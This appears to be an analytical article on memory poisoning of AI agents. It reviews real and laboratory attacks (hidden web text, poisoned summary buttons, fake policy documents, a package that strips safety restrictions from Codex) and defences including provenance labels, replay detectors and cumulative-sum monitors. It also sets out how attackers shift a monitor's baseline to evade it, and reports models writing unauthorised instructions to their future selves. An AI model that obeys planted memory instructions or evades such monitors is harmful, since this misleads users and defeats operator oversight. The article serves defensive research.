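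Dash and colleagues describe a process that could produce such a shift from a single insertion. Hermes can turn a finished task into a reusable procedure and revise it after each use. If the procedure contains a hostile step that causes no error, Hermes may treat that step as proven and build on it in later revisions. In their tests, Hermes saved a poisoned procedure in 58.3 per cent of attempts, and 61.7 per cent of the saved ones influenced a later session. They did not follow any procedure through repeated revisions to see whether it became more harmful.

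## Recommendation poisoning found on commercial websites

In the experiments so far, the attackers were researchers. The best-documented attempts outside the laboratory come from ordinary companies that want more customers. Microsoft (2026) published the main account in February and calls the practice AI recommendation poisoning.

Many websites have a button for summarising the page with an AI assistant. Clicking it opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. In the cases Microsoft found, the request also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to favour it in future. The visitor gets the summary and may never read the rest of the request. Because the instruction arrives in the visitor's session, the assistant may store it as one of the visitor's preferences.

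### What Microsoft counted

Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers reviewed links in email traffic that pointed to AI assistants. They found 50 distinct requests of this kind (the post also says "over 50") from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services and recipe sites. One of the companies sold security products. The most aggressive requests contained a complete sales pitch for the assistant to remember. Every case involved a real business, although one request promoted a web address easily confused with a well-known site's.

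The figure of 50 counts different requests, not clicks or people affected. One request on a popular page could have reached thousands of assistants, and another none. The true number of companies is probably higher than the emails show, because the buttons sit on websites and many of their links never appear in an email. Microsoft also found free tools and website plugins that generate such links, so copying the practice takes little skill.

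Microsoft provides much less evidence about the effect. Its post uses a fictional website to illustrate how one click can leave an entry in an assistant's memory, but does not report how many entries were saved or recommendations changed among real users. Microsoft says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in its own assistant, Copilot.

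The harms in the post are invented scenarios. In one, a finance director commits millions to a supplier that the assistant recommends because of a button clicked weeks before. Microsoft observed attempts to plant recommendations, not a purchase that resulted from one, though the post says after the scenario that this "isn't a thought experiment". Microsoft also sells software that can search for these links, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem.

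Some of the attempts may well have worked, since most of the memory systems in MemoryDojo's tests readily saved hostile text. Successful attempts would be hard to spot because a recommendation for a real company looks normal, like the $49.99 T-shirt in AgentLAB. If an assistant only gives advice, a person still makes the decision. But if the office's purchasing assistant remembered one supplier as the most reliable, it could move orders to that supplier without exceeding its £100 limit.

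Entries that were already saved may also outlast the fix, since blocking new ones doesn't necessarily remove them. Microsoft does not report searching users' memories for such entries. It advises people to check what their assistant remembers, delete entries they don't recognise, and consider clearing the memory if they have clicked doubtful links. Clearing the memory is similar to restoring a server, but it depends on the user suspecting something, whereas Castro and Liskov restored servers on a timer.

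### Demonstrations on commercial products

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had already shown a more harmful effect in October 2025. *When AI Remembers Too Much* describes a travel assistant that Unit 42 built on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a commercial service for running agents. The assistant could book trips and read web pages, and it saved a summary of each session to a separate memory for each user.

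In the demonstration, a user asked the assistant to read a web page that contained hidden text. The assistant answered normally. When the session ended, the model that summarized it included the attacker's instructions in the summary. Bedrock then loaded that summary into the assistant's instructions for each new session. When the user returned several days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking and also sent its details to the attacker's server, with no visible sign to the user.

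This shows that a single page can change an agent's later actions without the attacker returning, and that the change can enter through an automatic summary nobody requested. Unit 42 reports one worked example and no success rate, so we can't tell from it how often the attack would succeed. The researchers also didn't turn on Bedrock's protection against hostile instructions. Amazon considers the problem easy to prevent with Bedrock's built-in features, and Unit 42 agrees that they can stop this particular attack.

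The theft was easier for the operator to detect than for the user. Bedrock can log every request and response, along with the agent's reasoning and tool use. The agent's plan included the attacker's steps, so an operator who kept and read those logs could have found them. Otherwise, the instructions could have stayed in memory for up to 365 days, the longest retention period developers can set.

Cisco later demonstrated a similar weakness in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), one of the researchers explains that the attack only required a developer to do something routine: open a project from an outside source and approve the agent's suggestion to install missing components. Hostile content then reached the agent's memory and general settings, where it affected other projects and survived restarts. According to Cisco,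 the poisoned agent presented insecure practices as good ones and gave no warnings.

Cisco reported the problem to Anthropic, which stopped including users' stored memories in the system prompt, the instructions that carry the most weight with a model. The change greatly limits the attack route Cisco found, though the researcher asks how many other tools still treat everything in their memory as reliable.

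### A recognised risk

The same researcher helps lead the work on memory poisoning at OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software security risks. In December 2025, OWASP published a list of the ten most critical risks for AI agents, developed with more than 100 experts (OWASP, 2025). The sixth is memory and context poisoning, which Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* summarises as planting false knowledge, biasing an agent's logic or triggering hidden behaviour across sessions or agents.

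Microsoft classifies its cases as *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, a closely related technique in the catalogue of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. MITRE defines the technique as manipulating what an agent's model reads to persistently change how the agent behaves.

Specialists put a risk on these lists if they consider it serious enough to plan for, even if they haven't counted incidents. The OWASP category seems to include induced drift. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06*, a security vendor's summary, lists "long-term memory drift", in which repeated small changes shift what an agent has stored. It separately lists the spread of contaminated memory between cooperating agents. Experts have therefore foreseen the gradual form of the attack, but that isn't evidence that anyone has used it.

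### Has anyone confirmed harm?

As of early December 2026, no public report seems to confirm that anyone suffered a loss because an attacker poisoned a deployed agent's memory. Much of the recent press coverage warns of what an attacker could do. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reported in August on a threat model from the security company Forcepoint, in which an agent trusts hidden web text weeks after reading it. O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, quotes a threat analyst who describes much the same sequence.

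The clearest case from autumn 2026 is a form of advertising. Check Point's *Prompt Adware* (2026) describes a circulating package of files that people install to remove safety restrictions from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The package also rewrites Codex's general instructions so that the agent answers a simple greeting with an advertisement for a service that provides access to language models.

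In this case researchers confirmed that the behaviour changed, whereas with Microsoft's links only the attempt was confirmed. But Drimel (2026), in *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk*, writes that Check Point saw no theft of company data and has no indication that the advertised service is malicious. In Check Point's tests, Claude Code recognised the inserted instruction and refused to follow it. The effect is also very conspicuous, since the advertisement appears when the user says hello. Drimel worries more that the same method could quietly bias technical advice.

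In a possibly more serious case, the security company Socket reported in May 2026 that a criminal campaign had spread cryptocurrency-stealing software through 34 packages. Yang and colleagues cite the report alongside the Microsoft and Unit 42 findings as a sign that memory can make a brief exposure last, but they don't explain what part an agent's memory played or whether anybody lost money because of it.

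### Gradual, or hidden for long?

None of these public attacks was designed to be gradual. Each needed one successful step, whether a click on a button, a visit to a page or the installation of a package. The assistant's memory changes only once, although the biased recommendation can recur for months and a user may slowly come to rely on the favoured company.

None of them documents an attack that went unnoticed for a long time, either. Microsoft searched 60 days of traffic but does not say how long the buttons had been online, so some may have worked unnoticed for months before that. In Unit 42's example, the interval was several days, and the researchers knew about the attack throughout. The effect in the Codex case would have been visible from the first greeting, but the user might not have known its source.

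### Why silence is weak evidence

Only attacks that somebody found get reported, and the methods for finding them work best on simple attacks. Microsoft suggests searching for links whose text contains words typical of memory instructions, which works because the companies wrote the whole instruction into the link. This search would miss a false claim divided among several ordinary-looking pages, like the split entries in MemPoison. It would also miss an instruction hidden in a document that somebody asked an assistant to read, unless such a link was also involved.

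People who use these tools often miss changes too. In Embrace The Red's *Windsurf*, a security researcher who specialises in such attacks writes that the coding tool Windsurf saved memories a few times during regular use and he did not notice right away. Most users check less carefully than he does, and Microsoft points out that even users who suspected a problem would not know how to check.

Someone who finds a strange entry may be unable to prove where it came from, because Microsoft's search covers at most the last 30 days. If an assistant saved an entry on 1 March and its owner noticed it on 1 June, the record of the original click would be gone. The owner could delete the entry but would have no confirmed incident to report.

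The model itself may write the entry. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a disclosure OpenAI made in September. During training, some models wrote unauthorised instructions into the summaries they used to continue long tasks. The text resembled an attack, although no outsider was involved. OpenAI found 27 such summaries in one training run of an unreleased model, and at least one of the instructions changed later behaviour.

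A rough calculation shows how much these obstacles matter. If there have been N gradual attacks, and each has an independent chance p of being noticed, recognised as an attack and made public, then

$$P(\text{no public report}) = (1 - p)^N$$

Suppose there have been 20. If victims notice half of such attacks and publish a fifth of those they notice, p is 10 per cent, and the chance of hearing nothing is about 12 per cent. If they notice only one in 50, p falls to 0.4 per cent and the chance of silence rises to about 92 per cent. Somebody who began by thinking that 20 attacks and none were equally likely should now put the chance of 20 at about 11 per cent in the first case and 48 per cent in the second. (These rates are invented, since nobody has measured them.)

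So the better hidden an attack is, the less a defender can conclude from the lack of news about it. That doesn't show that such attacks are happening, and they may still be rare, because an attacker has little need for patience while a single click or page is enough. That could change if assistants become better at rejecting single instructions, as Copilot apparently has.

Operators could record every change to an agent's memory, along with the source of each change, and keep those records at least as long as the memories. Any future lack of reported attacks would then be better evidence that none had occurred. With Bedrock's longest retention setting, operators would need to keep a year of records, whereas Microsoft's search covers 30 days.

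## Poisoned memory mistaken for a faulty model

If an agent misbehaves because of a false memory entry but its operator blames the model, the repair leaves the entry in place. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) call this mistake the Misattribution Gap, and in May they published an experiment designed to measure it.

### A document that reads like company policy

In the experiment, three agents prepare reports for a company's board. The first looks up records and policies, the second summarises the rules, and the third writes the report. They share a document store, and the software adds their output to it after each session. Company rules forbid certain details in the reports, such as customer numbers. The attacker, who can only upload documents, uploads one that reads like a genuine compliance policy but leads the agents to include forbidden details.

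The store saves the document without recording who supplied it, so it has the same standing as the company's real policies. In later sessions, with no further action by the attacker after the upload, the agents retrieve the document because it resembles their queries and follow it as they would any other policy.

The document raised the share of outputs that broke the rule by 69 percentage points on average with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, and by 51 to 64 points with four other small open models. These figures must depend heavily on the language model that judged the outputs, because it found the forbidden detail in 87.7 per cent of them, while a plain text search found it in only 19.5 per cent. Ahad and colleagues explain that many outputs conveyed the detail without naming it. If the judge counted too many outputs as containing the detail, the real effect is smaller.

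They also simulated 20 sessions with the 14 most effective documents. The share of outputs that still obeyed the rule fell to about a fifth of its first-session level within five sessions and then stayed there. This is a kind of drift, since the harm grew without further action by the attacker, but it took only a few sessions. Whether that is slow depends on how often the agents work. Five more sessions would take over a year at a company that reports quarterly, and less than a week at one that reports daily.

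### Who gets the blame

Ahad and colleagues tested whether an investigator would find the cause of 64 failures, all due to poisoned documents. They used three methods from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), in which a language model looks for the mistake in the log of a failed run. The model may read the whole log at once, repeatedly choose the half that contains the mistake, or go through the log step by step.

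| Method | Blamed memory | Blamed the model | Could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Repeated halving | 0 | 64 | 0 |
| Step by step | 0 | 0 | 64 |

According to the paper's abstract, the attribution system identified the model as the cause of all 64 failures, but only one of the three methods did so. Another did no better than chance, and the third was always inconclusive. Ahad and colleagues assume that a company with an inconclusive result would retrain the model anyway, but it might just as well check the memory.

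They compare the results with a success rate of 53.5 per cent that Zhang and colleagues reported for ordinary failures. A method with that accuracy would get all 64 cases wrong with probability

$$(1 - 0.535)^{64} \approx 5 \times 10^{-22}$$

The 53.5 per cent figure is impressive, but the comparison is weak because Zhang and colleagues did not design their methods to choose between a model and its memory. The figure measures how often the best method named the right agent in a team. That method named the right step only 14.2 per cent of the time.

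The experiment also included no cases in which the model was at fault. A method that attributes every failure to the model would score 0 out of 64 here and 64 out of 64 on a set of model faults. Without such a set, we can't tell whether the halving method analyzed the evidence incorrectly or gives the same answer regardless of the evidence.

### How the cases were chosen

The researchers selected 70 documents from 117 candidates. A language model had derived 87 of the candidates from public regulations and similar texts, and the researchers had written the other 30. Three reviewers, who didn't know they were taking part in a security study, screened the 87 for plausibility and for anything that looked harmful. They did not review the other 30. The published instructions also appear to contain an error, because they define 1 as highly concerning and 5 as no concern, yet the researchers kept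 documents that averaged 2.5 or less.

A document counted as valid if it passed two safety classifiers, changed the agents' behaviour and came up in most of their searches. Of the 70 documents, 65 met these conditions. The other five failed because gpt-oss-20b included the forbidden detail even without them. The paper doesn't explain why the attribution test used 64 cases instead of 65. Elsewhere it describes a set of 64 made up of three groups, but one group seems to reuse eight documents with several models, so some documents may be counted more than once.

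All 64 failures happened in the laboratory. Microsoft found 31 companies trying to plant memory entries. Ahad and colleagues misread this finding when they write that 31 organisations are already caught in a cycle of useless retraining.

### What the classifiers missed

According to the abstract, four safety classifiers made no detections at 510 checkpoints. The body of the paper gives 508 checkpoints, and only two of the classifiers, AprielGuard and Granite Guardian, made no detections. LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20 per cent of the final reports. WildGuard flagged 30 per cent of them and 14 per cent of the documents at upload. An operator running all four would have received some warnings.

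AprielGuard's failure is still notable because its developers trained it to recognise memory poisoning. It detected none of the 65 valid cases, which was guaranteed because a document had to pass AprielGuard to count as valid, but it also missed the five excluded documents. It caught all ten examples of two older attacks. When the researchers stripped five documents down to bare commands, AprielGuard caught only one, while WildGuard caught four. The policy language therefore explains part of the failure, and AprielGuard's weakness against this kind of request probably explains some of the rest.

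In 59 of the 65 valid cases, gpt-oss-20b cited the document as its authority in its written reasoning before it broke the rule. The classifiers read only the finished report. A reviewer who read the reasoning would have had a lead pointing to the document in those 59 cases.

This also weakens the paper's main theoretical claim, that no audit of the model can distinguish poisoned memory from a faulty model. The proof treats the hostile document and a harmless substitute as interchangeable in the log because neither sets off a classifier. But the log contains the text of both, which a person can read. An operator can also run the same task with a memory known to be clean. If the violation stops, the memory was probably the cause, and if it continues, suspicion falls on the model. The paper includes a similar comparison, used to measure how much each document changed behaviour. So investigators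 seem to miss the difference because of where they look, which is easier to fix than an impossibility proof would suggest.

### The wrong repair

In the paper's opening scenario, a company retrains its model, and the violation stops but returns one reporting cycle later. The researchers did not test this by retraining a model, but the logic is sound because retraining replaces only the program, whereas Castro and Liskov's recovery procedure restores a server's program and also checks its data. A retrained agent is like a "cured" machine that can't detect that its data are corrupt.

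Castro and Liskov's replicas could also compare their copies with each other, but three agents that share one store have no second copy to check. Mistaking a faulty model for poisoned memory is also harmful, because wiping the agent's memory destroys useful entries and leaves the fault in place.

Ahad and colleagues propose a more direct test. They remove one entry at a time, starting with those the agents retrieve most often, and rerun the task three times after each removal, until the violation stops. The test identified the document responsible in 21 of the 24 cases where the violation could be reproduced, and flagged no document in 14 harmless scenarios. These figures come from the sixth version of the experiment, after several adjustments. Earlier versions identified the document in 76 to 84 per cent of all 25 attacks, and two of them raised a false alarm.

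In the three remaining cases, gpt-oss-20b kept including patient identifiers after the document was gone, because the memory store was by then full of earlier reports and clinical terms that suggested them. MemoryDojo's propagated entries cause the same problem when only the original is deleted.

### Recording where an entry came from

If the store had recorded the document's origin, or provenance, the agents could have treated it with more caution. In the version Ahad and colleagues tested, the software labels every outside document when it is saved and removes instructions about what to include before an agent reads it. The label has to stay with the entry. An earlier system, FIDES, kept its labels only during a session. It lost them in 101 of 110 tests, and the attack succeeded in all 101.

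Lasting labels blocked 107 of the 110 attacks. In a separate set of 55 tests, they blocked 38. All 24 attacks on financial reports failed, but on health records the labels blocked none of eight attacks with gpt-oss-20b and one of eight with Mistral-7B. The labels survived in every case, but the models had inferred the forbidden detail from other material in the store, which the software did not treat as suspect.

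An agent's own summaries cause a further problem. If an agent summarises a stranger's document, the summary may enter the store as the agent's own work, with no label. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, addresses this by making trust hereditary. Anything an agent or tool produces receives the lowest trust level among the materials that went into it:

$$\ell(y) = \min_i \ell(x_i)$$

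Here y is the new entry, the x's are its sources, and ℓ is the trust level. Rewording a hostile text therefore can't raise its trust level. If an untrusted entry pushes the agent toward a consequential action, such as a payment to a particular account, the software blocks the action unless two independent trusted sources support it or the user approves that exact action. Agreement among untrusted entries doesn't count as support.

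In tests on eight leading models, attacks that disguised an entry's origin succeeded up to 68 per cent of the time against existing kinds of defence and never against this one. Louck also used a computer to check every possible state of a small version of the system, with three entries and up to two sessions, and found no way to bypass the rule.

The guarantee depends on correct labels, which the software assigns according to the channel an entry arrives through. It could mislabel instructions from the links Microsoft found, because they arrive as requests in the visitor's own session and might get the highest trust level. The same could happen to a false policy uploaded through an employee's account. Louck also accepts that the system reduces biased answers without eliminating them, since it only blocks actions. A recommendation for the wrong supplier could still get through.

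Provenance labels would do little to protect the office with the purchasing assistant. If a supplier raised its prices by 5 per cent a week to push the limit up, each new limit would be based on the manager's genuine approval, so every label would be correct.

### A detector that its author rejected

Other defences look for suspicious behaviour and ignore where an entry came from. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) studied attacks in which a false memory leads an agent to email information to an outsider. If the outsider's address exists only in memory, and the agent has to use a tool to read its memory, the log must show a memory lookup before the email. All 289 successful attacks in the relevant tests showed this pattern. A classifier trained on the logs separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUC of 0.99.

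The earliest version of the study measured false alarms only in sessions where an attack had failed. Leong then ran 4,160 ordinary sessions on 13 models, in which an agent used stored facts, such as a meeting time, to write to its own team. The detector raised false alarms in 24.7 per cent of sessions where looking up memory was optional and 57.6 per cent of those where it was required. It flagged every session in which the agent checked its memory before sending an email. Models that habitually do this, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, had false-alarm rates between 76 and 100 per cent. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 sent their emails without looking anything up and triggered no alarms.

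Leong therefore withdrew an earlier recommendation and now advises against using the detector alone. The attack requires the lookup, but a careful assistant also performs it.

How much a false-alarm rate matters depends on how rare attacks are. If a share π of sessions are attacks, and the detector catches a share r of them and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of its alarms that are correct is

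$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi) f}$$

Suppose 100 of 10,000 sessions are attacks, and the detector catches them all. At the lower false-alarm rate, it also flags 24.7 per cent of the 9,900 harmless sessions, which is about 2,445. Of its 2,545 alarms, 100 are correct, or 3.9 per cent. At the higher rate, 1.7 per cent of alarms are correct. If only one session in a thousand is an attack, even the lower rate produces about 250 false alarms for every correct one.

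The detector in this example already catches every attack, so better detection can't help. If one session in a hundred is an attack, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 per cent for half the alarms to be correct.

Leong tried to reduce false alarms by also checking whether the email was going outside the company. That fails in a business that writes to clients, since the combined check still flagged 58 of 129 legitimate emails to outsiders. The detector can also miss real attacks. When the software inserted poisoned examples directly into the agent's context, without a tool call, the log showed no memory lookup for any of 141 successful attacks.

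### DriftGuard: replay the task without the entry

*DriftGuard* addresses a more specific question, whether the agent would have acted differently without a particular memory entry. Answering it takes many replays, which the researchers run in advance and use to train a faster model.

1. They stop a recorded task just before the agent acts, and save the state of its tools and surroundings.
2. They take one of the four entries the agent has retrieved. A language model rewrites it to remove any suspected harmful instruction and keep the useful facts.
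3. They run the rest of the task twice from the saved point, once with the original entry and once with the rewritten one. Everything else stays the same.
4. They record whether the rewriting changed the agent's next action, stopped an attack, stopped a breach of the rules, or let a failed task succeed.
5. They do this three times and keep the majority answer for each of the four effects.
6. They train a model with seven billion parameters to predict these effects from what is known before the agent acts: the task, the history so far, the entry and the other retrieved entries.

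The trained model gives each retrieved entry four probabilities, and the highest becomes the entry's risk score. If the score reaches a threshold, the software has the entry rewritten before the agent sees it.

The table shows the results with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent and the false-alarm rate held at 10 per cent. The values in the last column come from applying the formula above to the other two columns.

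| Test set | Entries that cause drift | Share of these caught | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 72.6% | 46% |
| MINJA | 6.4% | 66.8% | 31% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 55.2% | 19% |

*DriftGuard* did better than leading general-purpose models given the same information. The best of these models on MPBench, Claude Opus 5, caught 39.8 per cent. But if only one in a hundred retrieved entries caused drift, 5 to 7 per cent of *DriftGuard*'s alarms would be correct, which is not far above the figure for Leong's detector.

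A false alarm does less harm here, however, because it leads to a rewritten note instead of interrupting a person. *DriftGuard* can therefore use very low thresholds, between 0.033 and 0.093 when it was tested as a defence. Across three attacks and three sets of tasks, it cut the attack success rate from 20–77 per cent to 3–6 per cent. With the next best defence, A-MemGuard, the rate was 7–14 per cent. Agents also completed more of their tasks with *DriftGuard*, but these comparisons were made under attack and don't show how it affects performance when there is no attack. Some loss is likely, since task success collapsed when the researchers set the threshold so low that nearly every entry was rewritten.

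The defence added an average of 1.52 seconds and 986 tokens to each task. Replaying the task for every entry would take about 20 times as long. Training requires most of the computation. With four entries and three repetitions, each action requires 15 partial runs (three with the original entries and 12 with one rewritten), so a task with ten actions needs 150. The researchers do not guarantee that the trained model will recognise attacks unlike those it learned from.

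### Harm spread over many entries

They also acknowledge that changing one entry at a time does not capture how entries interact. Gao and colleagues' MemPoison tests showed that entries can mislead jointly. Replays that each remove one entry can still expose an attack that needs all of its entries. But when any one entry is enough for the attack to work, removing one changes nothing, so each looks harmless. This redundancy can arise even if the attacker didn't plan it, because an agent that saves records of its own poisoned work creates extra copies of the poisoned content.

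Gradual drift is harder still to trace. Suppose the purchasing assistant keeps its 52 weekly approvals as separate notes and works out its spending limit from all of them. The limit is now about £1,260, so the assistant lets a £900 order through without asking the manager. Removing any one note would lower the limit only to about £1,200, so replaying the order 52 times, with a different note removed each time, would show no change. The assistant would ask the manager only if at least seven notes were removed together.

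Testing every combination is impractical, since 30 entries can be combined in more than a billion ways. *MemAudit* (2026) looks for a set of entries whose removal reduces the harm, which suits joint effects better in principle. But it begins with a harmful event that someone has already noticed, and the office has had none. (Monitoring outcomes over time may be a better way to notice a problem like this.)

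Provenance could make the search much shorter, even where every entry comes from a trusted source. If each note records which supplier's order led to it, an operator can remove one supplier's notes at a time and replay the task, which would take eight replays in an office with eight suppliers. If one supplier's orders led to all 52 increases, removing those notes would bring the limit back to £100, and the assistant would ask before spending £900.

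## How much harm can pass a monitor before it raises an alarm

Tracing a harmful memory entry is slow and starts only after somebody notices the harm. A monitor that counts harmful outcomes can raise an alarm without identifying the cause, whereas *DriftGuard* and similar detectors have to inspect the memory itself. But the defender needs to know how much harm an attacker can cause without triggering the alarm. Researchers have proved a limit on this harm for some monitors, and it depends heavily on whether the attacker can shift the monitor's standard of normal behaviour.

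### Detectors that learn from the data they watch

Intrusion detectors for websites had this problem long before AI agents existed. They learn what ordinary requests look like and flag unusual ones. Because traffic changes over time, operators let the detectors keep learning, so anyone who sends requests can influence what counts as ordinary.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far an attacker can shift one simple detector. It treats each request as a point, averages the points to find a centre, and flags any request further from the centre than a fixed radius. The attacker wants it to accept a hostile request outside that radius. They can't alter old data, but they can add new points inside the radius that pull the centre towards the hostile request. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the detector's exact state,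 and they measure the centre's shift in radii.

If the detector keeps all its data, i hostile points can move the centre by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, where n is the number of original points. If it keeps only a fixed window of n points, so that new data replace old, the shift can reach i/n radii. The table applies these formulas to a detector with 1,000 original points when every new point is hostile.

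| Shift of the centre | Hostile points needed, all data kept | Hostile points needed, fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | about 1,720 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | about 6,390 | 2,000 |
| 3 radii | about 19,090 | 3,000 |

Keeping all past data makes the detector much harder to move, but also slow to follow legitimate change, which was the reason for letting it learn.

The limit becomes far stronger if the attacker supplies only part of the new data. For a share ν of hostile points, the expected shift D with a fixed window satisfies

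$$E(D) \le \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

however long the attack lasts. Each hostile point pushes the centre away from where it started, and each ordinary point pulls it back, more strongly the further it has moved. The two forces balance at ν/(1 − ν). With 5 per cent of the data, the attacker can move the centre by about 0.05 radii, with 15 per cent by 0.18, and with half the data by a full radius. Patience doesn't help them beyond that point.

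The argument assumes that ordinary data stay centred on the same place, so it doesn't cover a year in which the ordinary traffic also drifts. It also assumes at first that the detector goes on accepting ordinary requests. In practice, a detector whose centre has moved starts to reject some of them, and the rejected ones no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the false-alarm rate exceeds a cap α, the operator restores a safe copy of the detector and switches off learning. The limit then becomes

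$$E(D) \le \frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

With a 5 per cent share and a cap of 0.5 per cent, this is 0.058 radii, only slightly more than before.

They tested the theory on real web traffic and 20 kinds of exploit. The exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, so the attacker needed to control between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of the traffic to hide them. For one exploit the formula predicted 15.2 per cent, and in a simulation the attack failed with 14 per cent of the traffic and succeeded with 16.

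Kloft and Laskov point out that a busy website has so many visitors that an attacker would need a lot of resources to supply even a few per cent of its traffic. An agent usually has far fewer sources. In an office with eight equal suppliers, each provides 12.5 per cent of the orders, which would have been enough to hide five of the 20 exploits. The comparison is loose, since orders aren't web requests, but a limit that depends on the attacker's share probably protects a busy public service better than a personal assistant.

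### The water plant

Some detectors seemed to resist this kind of manipulation without special protection. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, used recordings from a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. Their detector used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the sensor readings and then reconstructs them, and raised an alarm when the reconstruction differed too much from the readings. They retrained it repeatedly, using only data that had raised no alarm. The simulated attacker knew everything about the detector and could falsify sensor readings, for example to report a low water level in a full tank.

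Kravchik and Shabtai tried to hide ten recorded attacks in this way. They could not hide any at full size, but they could hide four after scaling them down to between a third and 70 per cent of the original size. One of the four was then so small that it passed without any manipulation. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of the four, and halving the alarm threshold stopped the other. Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that physical laws make such a detector hard to fool, because a false water level also has to fit the flow into the tank.

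Ten months later, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) contradicted that conclusion. It revisited seven of the ten attacks on the same plant and tested two methods of hiding them. One method hid six of the attacks regardless of how many readings the detector examined at once. It also hid the seventh, except when the usual alarm threshold was halved and the detector examined longer stretches of readings. On artificial data, an attacker with unlimited time could get the detector to accept almost any target.

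The later study simulated its attacks by altering normal recordings, so its test differs from the earlier one. Kravchik and colleagues also doubt that an attacker would have unlimited time, since normal changes in the plant would undo the manipulation and an operator would be more likely to notice it as time passed. They found that a lower threshold and longer stretches of readings made the detector harder to fool. On this plant's data, the threshold could fall to a quarter of its usual value without causing false alarms.

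Still, the reversal supports Kloft and Laskov's point, made ten years earlier, that experiments can't establish that a system is secure, because security concerns what an attacker could do and not what happens on average. The plant is also a favourable case, because no physical law connects an assistant's choice of supplier with anything else the assistant records.

### Adding up small excesses

An operator can avoid the problem of a shifting standard by fixing it in advance. The usual way to detect slow change against a fixed standard is a cumulative sum, which dates from the 1950s. The monitor subtracts an allowance k from each new measurement x and adds the result to a running total that never falls below zero:

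$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

It raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold A. Small excesses that would never trigger an alarm separately can do so together.

Suppose such a monitor watches the purchasing assistant's spending limit, which rose by 5 per cent a week. The monitor allows a rise of 2 per cent a week and raises an alarm when the excess adds up to 10 percentage points. The excess is 3 points a week, so the total reaches 12 and triggers the alarm in the fourth week, when the limit is about £122.

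But a limit that rises by exactly 2 per cent a week adds nothing to the sum. It reaches £280 after a year and the monitor stays silent. In general, as long as no alarm has sounded, the measurements over H steps add up to less than

$$kH + A$$

The first part grows for as long as the monitor runs, while the second is a fixed amount that an attacker can use up once. An operator could set the allowance at the normal rate of change, leaving an attacker no room below it, but chance variation would then eventually trigger the alarm. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a choice between false alarms and delayed detection. It also cites work suggesting that fixed standards may be inadequate for agents that learn. The operator may therefore have to revise the allowance occasionally, and each revision gives an attacker another chance to influence it.

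*SafeDream* (2026), a detector for multi-turn jailbreaks, applies a cumulative sum to the risk scores of successive messages. It cites a proof that no other method detects a change faster at a given false-alarm rate. But the proof concerns a sudden change from one known pattern to another, and induced drift is neither sudden nor known in advance. *Amplify, Don't Create* (2026) uses a similar sum to detect hostile instructions spread thinly over many events. It acknowledges that this use is non-standard and that its monitor has no calibrated false-alarm rate.

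A cumulative sum also can't show who caused a change. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) reviewed many drift detectors, including one of this type, and concluded that none could tell real change from change faked by an attacker. This matters less for a monitor that counts harm, because the operator wants to stop the harm whatever its cause.

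### A limit that holds against any attacker

A recent theorem gives a limit on harm together with a guaranteed false-alarm rate. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, observes that a one-off test before deployment can't restrain an attacker who waits until the test is over. The remedy is to keep recording, during deployment, whether each task ends in a harmful event. The operator chooses a reference rate p₀, the highest rate of harmful events that counts as normal.

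The monitor compares p₀ with a higher rate r by asking how much better r explains the record so far. After t tasks with K harmful events, the score for r is

$$L_t(r) = \left(\frac{r}{p_0}\right)^{K}\left(\frac{1-r}{1-p_0}\right)^{t-K}$$

Each harmful event raises the score and each harmless task lowers it. A monitor that tests a single value of r can therefore miss an agent that does harm more often than the reference rate p₀ but much less often than r. Suppose p₀ is 5 per cent and r is 50 per cent. A harmful event then multiplies the score by 10 and a harmless task multiplies it by 0.526. If an agent does harm in one task out of five, four times the reference rate, every five tasks multiply the score by 10 × 0.526⁴ ≈ 0.77, so the score falls even though the harm continues.

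Had the monitor tested for 20 per cent, the score would have doubled every five tasks. Singh therefore tests many rates at once. For a deployment of H tasks, the monitor spreads H rates evenly between p₀ and 1 and averages their scores:

$$M_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H} L_t(r_j)$$

The agent stops permanently if the score M reaches 1/α, which is 20 when α = 0.05. In the example, with H = 100, the rate closest to 20 per cent would push the average past 20 within 55 tasks even if all the other rates contributed nothing.

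As long as the true rate of harmful events is no higher than p₀, M behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and plays a game that is at best fair. The gambler's chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20, so the chance of a false alarm over the whole deployment is at most α.

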